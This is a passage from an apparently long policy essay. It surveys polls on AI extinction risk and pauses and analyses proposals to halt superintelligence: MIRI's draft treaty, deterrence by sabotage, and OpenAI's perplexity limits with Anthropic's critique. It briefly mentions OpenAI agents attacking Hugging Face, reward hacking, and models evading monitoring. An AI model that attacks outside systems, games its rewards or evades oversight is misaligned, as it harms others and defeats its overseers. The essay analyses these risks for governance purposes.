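Three years later, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in favour. Some supporters may have wanted only the bill's temporary pause, so the 68% figure may overstate support for a permanent ban. Separate questions on the pause and the ban would have been more informative.

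Other American polls that September show how much people's answers depend on the options they are given. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted to continue, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports. Slowing down does not appear among the options. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely and people preferred to slow it down.

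Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted companies to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the alternative is to carry on would probably settle for a slowdown.

Questions about extinction vary even more. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked a similar question in October, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results.

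| What Americans said about AI (2026) | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| At least a "moderate" risk that it destroys humanity | Politico, September | 63% |
| A "high risk" of human extinction | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 33% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June | 27% |
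| It will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico, September | 17% |

Campaigners and sceptics can both quote these results accurately, campaigners from the first row and sceptics from the last. It is easy for people to agree that they are "concerned" about extinction, because someone who puts the chance of it at 1% can reasonably be concerned.

People also worry about AI for reasons other than losing control of it. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% worried more about the agents. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

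Survey results also depend on who is asked. Two surveys used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. About 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, but about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

### When the question mentions competition

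If most Americans agreed with President Trump that limits on AI would let China take the lead, they might support safety rules in general but stop supporting them once a pollster mentioned that drawback.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. The wording favored that answer because it made the alternative sound careless. But the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll tested five versions of the argument that it would be better for America to have the technology than for China to have it, and most respondents rejected each one.

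However, CBS found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and fewer said the same of ending disease and ageing. Many people evidently want AI to be safe and also want their country to lead, so a poll can show which they prefer only if respondents have to choose.

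In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. In the Politico poll, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax.

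The best test would be to ask half the sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without that mention. Comparing separate polls is a poor substitute because their dates, samples and other wording also differ.

### Britain, Europe and China

Politico's September poll also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. About half supported a pause, ranging from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 30% and 40% wanted development to continue. Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes this as a majority for a pause, which overstates the result. Majorities in several of the countries said they could accept falling behind others if that made AI safer.

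In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI found that 60% of respondents would outlaw developing "smarter-than-human" AI, while 87% would make developers prove their systems safe before release. As in America, safety requirements were more popular than a ban. A more general survey by King's College London, *AI and the future of work* (2026), found that 41% of 2,000 people were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

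Continental Europeans seem less hostile to AI than Britons and Americans. A nine-country survey in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* found that 35% of them thought AI was already harming society, compared with 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans. But in seven EU countries in 2025, between 55% and 73% thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging development, according to YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*. The question was not specifically about extreme risk, so someone worried about privacy or jobs could have given the same answer.

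Chinese opinion appears to be much more favourable to AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. However, Ipsos's online samples in China are more urban and better educated than the population. People who like AI products may also still fear superintelligence. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly American and British research, warns against assuming that its findings apply elsewhere.

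### How much voters care

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. About 2% expected extinction and included AI, or roughly one in 13 of those expecting extinction, which made them hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

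This suggests that many respondents were not firmly convinced of their answers, since someone who firmly expected extinction would presumably care more about it than about petrol prices. Some may also have thought that politicians could do nothing about it.

People rate AI as more important when a pollster asks about it directly. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) describes a poll in which 81% of American voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and protecting jobs. Public First surveyed 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). The 6% figure is the best guide to how people vote, because respondents to that question could choose only two issues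 from all those that concerned them.

Those surveys came before the Hugging Face incident, and AI may matter more to voters now. But the incident seems to have had little effect on how many people think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and in AP-NORC's October poll, 64% thought it was developing too fast. The comparison is rough, partly because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

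Politicians behave as if they know that the public gives the issue low priority, or is at least uncertain about it. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

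### What legislators think

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships, one of 524 officials in spring 2022 and one of 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

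The large increase shows that officials can change their minds within a year. But these officials do not write national laws, and the risks most of them expected were surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The survey provides little evidence about whether members of Congress fear losing control of superintelligence.

In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people who work in national security. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the survey closed before that summer's incidents, and its lead author was sure that they would have influenced the results. The survey is therefore mainly useful as a baseline for a later one.

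Public statements are a poor substitute for surveys of national legislators. The 93 members at Westminster who backed ControlAI's campaign chose to sign, and the others may have stayed silent out of disagreement, caution or lack of time. A confidential poll of MPs or members of Congress would be more useful if it asked separately about compulsory testing, a moratorium and a permanent ban, and reported how many legislators refused to take part.

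Researchers can also gauge lawmakers' attention to AI by counting mentions of it in parliamentary records. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21% in 2024 and had increased more than ninefold since 2016. These counts are good evidence of attention to AI in general, but they don't separate debates about the risk of human extinction from debates about other AI issues, such as its use in homework.

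Counting uses of "extinction", "loss of control" and "superintelligence" would be more relevant, but someone would have to read the passages, because a minister who dismisses the risk of extinction also uses the word. In American records from September 2026 onwards, a search for "super intelligence" will also return officials talking about ordinary chatbots.

### Data centres and the November elections

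The local votes in November 2026 to restrict data centres may not reflect opposition to superintelligence, even though companies train frontier AI in data centres.

Earlier polls suggest otherwise. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes a poll in which 18% gave water use as a major concern about data centres, 18% gave energy use, and 14% said their main concern was a negative view of AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes another, in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. People who mainly feared human extinction would probably not change their answer over a few dollars a month.

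Some people no doubt voted against a data centre because they feared what companies would train there, but the ballots did not record their reasons. A voter who fears superintelligence might still have supported a local data centre for the tax revenue, since the company could otherwise easily build it in another state.

The congressional election results are also hard to interpret. In AP-NORC's poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on it. Many voters who cared about AI therefore had no obvious way to express that concern by choosing a party.

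### Concern and legislation

The gap between public opinion and law is widest on compulsory safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% were opposed, but no federal law requires companies to do so. The law may not be far from public opinion on a permanent ban, which 30% supported in the Future of Life Institute's poll, if that figure is a fair measure.

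*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that growing concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy. One likely reason is that the issue is a low priority, and another may be disagreement about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee it, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Voter surveys cannot show how much lobbying matters or whether ministers privately doubt the danger.

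Politicians may also shape public opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to adopt their party leaders' views on divisive issues. If so, majority support among Republicans for the Sanders–Casar proposal could shrink if Trump campaigned against it, and a president who supported compulsory testing would probably find that most voters already agreed.

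## Treaty designs and theories of why states hold back

The bills in London and Washington would have governments seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The most complete design for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they admit that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement".

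### The MIRI agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which others could join later. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body that did the daily work. Other states would have a reason to sign, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside the coalition.

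The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would rarely have to apply this definition, because the treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded its numerical limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
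| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Ban |
| Connecting AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored sites |

The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so training a prohibited model on unmonitored chips is impractical.

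The treaty's ban on training starts at a tenth of the compute threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek's V3, which the bill's pause would not have covered, used about three times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a low compute threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

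Governments would have 120 days to find every large group of chips and bring it under monitoring. Inspectors would then check that data centres were running existing models and not training new ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100 chips, but that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

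The treaty would also ban or supervise research into better training methods, faster AI chips, and training across scattered computers. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, by the paper's estimate, so tracking many of the most important people might be feasible.

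A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that had never joined. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. But the Charter's wording is "if an armed attack occurs", and states dispute how far it permits them to strike first.

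The rule on surprise inspections is a weak point because every Council member must approve them, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired the rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to look for violations, and each would have inspectors at declared sites anyway. On the three measures from Abbott and colleagues, the treaty would have high obligation and precision but limited delegation, much like the US–Soviet arms treaties.

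The halt is a moratorium that could last for decades. Leaders could lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full treaty. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be one such early step.

### What inspectors could check in earlier treaties

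| Treaty | What outsiders can check | Who checks | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that produce them | The IAEA, at more than 700 sites | North Korea left and built nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Very little | Nobody has the job | The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Production figures, and gases in the air | Governments report; scientists measure the air | Factories secretly made a banned gas in the 2010s, many of them in eastern China |

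Training a frontier model resembles making nuclear material because both need large, expensive sites and equipment that few companies can supply. AI research is more like biology, since a small team can do it with ordinary equipment and the same work can have both harmless and dangerous uses. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose commercial and military secrets. AI companies would have similar fears about inspectors who could read their training code and data.

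Air samples exposed secret factories making gases banned under the ozone treaty, but no equivalent test exists for AI. The treaty also had an economic advantage, since chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases they gave up. AI companies could keep selling their existing models, but investors have funded them in the expectation of much more.

The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An equivalent treaty for AI would limit large training runs but not research.

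### Objections to a ban

Scher and colleagues reject that compromise because better algorithms would gradually make it ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would, in just over four years, take only 10^24. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

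One objection is that banning research doesn't solve the problem if nobody can verify the ban. An algorithm may be only a few pages of mathematics, and the paper acknowledges that a project outside the current approach might need only a few researchers and common hardware. It responds that most researchers want legal, paid work, and that inspectors would allow only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 operations. That would probably slow secret research without stopping it, so the treaty would delay superintelligence for an uncertain length of time.

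Recent evidence makes the problem look worse. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Some of these were presumably smaller models, but a rule that starts at 10^26 operations could miss much of what a leading company sells.

Another objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments, one of them a one-party state, would control the world's AI chips and decide what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues reply that an obedient superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. The comparison is fair, but it applies only if someone learns to control superintelligence, which they think unlikely to happen in time. Their suggested safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and openness, would also depend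 on governments that have good reasons to keep AI secret.

A halt could also delay cures. The draft permits AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery, and the technical body could let medical projects exceed the limits. But general models would stop improving, and the loss could be large. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that AI solved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and AI might make comparable advances in medicine.

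Whether the delay is worth it depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as in about 133 years of delay. A 1% chance is equivalent to only about 13 years of delay, and the halt might last longer than that. This calculation assumes that a halt removes the risk completely and ignores future generations, but it shows why people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether to delay the cures.

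### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a voluntary moratorium would be "toothless". In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that armies want some of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

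Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state came close to a superintelligence that could dominate its rivals or escape control, a rival would try to disable the project. The rival might start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling. It would use missiles later, if at all. Knowing this, a state would have little reason to start the project. The three consider this the default situation already, because large data centres are so hard to protect.

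Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty and very little trust. It overlaps with MIRI's treaty plan, though, since *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends inspections and shared off-switches, and the treaty permits sabotage as a last resort. The plans differ mainly in who decides that a project has gone too far. The treaty sets a published limit and a procedure for complaints, while under deterrence a single rival can make that judgment if it feels threatened.

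*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and these would help.

A state would also struggle to know when to act. OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a foreign spy might know even less about which training run was dangerous. The state could act too late if it waited for proof, but without proof it might attack a harmless project.

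### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed something milder. On 22 November 2026 one of its scientists, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt "common limits" and not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with companies showing adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

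Their preferred measure is perplexity, which they would use alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not propose that range as the limit.

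Altman and Brockman named no limit, date or enforcer either. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had said that the world would probably need an international authority able to inspect and audit the most advanced projects. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the 2026 proposal leaves open what part governments would play. It adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from the company's internal code.

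Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises OpenAI for sharing its data and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but finds it inadequate as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without changing that measurement. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses:

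| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure once it became a target. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards encourage reward hacking.

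Different companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Measuring perplexity per character on an agreed text would correct for that difference, but not for the others.

Perplexity can reveal progress that counting operations would miss. If a company makes the first stage of training more efficient, its model's loss falls even though the amount of computation stays the same. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for that reason. A treaty could use both, and add the measures Kaplan favours: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. Kaplan also wants a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next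 one. According to Landymore, Anthropic had just adopted a 14-day wait of this kind. All of these limits would remain voluntary unless a government imposed them.

### A model of two states

A simple model helps explain when states would accept any of these plans. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, and the other gets −10. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0. But a race can end in a catastrophe, which leaves both states with −100. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if one state races and 8% if both do.

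If the other state holds back, racing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, which is less than the 6 from holding back. If the other state races, holding back is worth 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5 on average, which is worse than the −8 from racing. The table also gives the results if the chances of catastrophe are 1% and 1.6%.

| Chance of catastrophe (one races / both race) | Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
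|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 8% | Hold back | 6 | −14.5 |
| 5% / 8% | Race | 4.5 | −8 |
| 1% / 1.6% | Hold back | 6 | −10.9 |
| 1% / 1.6% | Race | 8.9 | −1.6 |

At the higher risk, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will too. Inspections could give it that confidence.

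At the lower risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states would still be better off if both held back, but each gains by cheating, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Perfect inspections would not be enough without the threat of a penalty, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would race and win. If the rival could stop the project half the time, leaving the racer with 0, racing would be worth 4.45 and holding back would again be the better choice.

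The switch comes at about p = 3.6%, where 10 − 110p = 6 and p is the chance of catastrophe when one state races. If the risk with two racers is always 1.6 times as high, a second switch comes at about 14%, above which a state should hold back even if its rival races.

Beliefs about risk therefore change the kind of problem diplomats have to solve. Trump implied a risk near zero when he called the warnings a hoax. Better inspections alone would give someone with that view no reason to stop. Vance's worry that China might not pause too is closer to the stag hunt, in which verification could change his answer. The two governments also have to agree about the risk to some extent. If one puts it at 1% and the other at 5%, the first will race and the second will follow. This is a practical reason to fund shared scientific assessments, even if they are not binding.

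The payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If a state thought losing the race was as bad as the catastrophe, scoring it −100 instead of −10, it would have to be more than 98% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself at the 5% risk of catastrophe.

Real competition also involves more than two players. If ten states or companies could build superintelligence, and each was independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 60%. The model also leaves out companies, which do most of the building. A government might sincerely decide to hold back while a company in its territory carried on. Finally, the model's states choose only once, but real governments can watch each other, retaliate and change course. This makes cooperation easier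 if nobody gains a decisive lead first.

### Other explanations

Rivalry only partly explains why official warnings have led to so few binding rules. Britain, for example, could require companies to let AISI test their models whatever China does.

Scientific uncertainty may be one reason states hold back, since experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that the gases it covered were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Uncertainty is also a better argument against a long ban than against compulsory testing and incident reports, which would reduce the uncertainty.

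Industry influence may explain domestic policy better than it explains the lack of a treaty. Companies have far more contact with ministers than campaigners do, and lobbying is a plausible reason why New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. But China's leaders have not proposed limits on capability either, despite their great power over Chinese companies, and some American companies now ask for common standards.

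Governments also hope that AI will bring growth. Macron used the Paris summit to promote investment, and Trump would accept safety rules only if they did not cost too much. But the export controls on Anthropic suggest that officials set aside hopes of growth when they believe a threat is immediate, so these hopes probably matter most when the danger seems distant or doubtful.

Short electoral terms might discourage leaders from making sacrifices whose benefits come after they leave office. This can't explain China's position, since Xi faces no competitive election, and it is a weaker explanation elsewhere if superintelligence could arrive within five years. Elections may do more harm by making promises unreliable. After the United States reversed its position between the Bletchley and Paris summits, a Chinese negotiator would have to wonder whether the next American president would keep to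 a halt meant to last decades.
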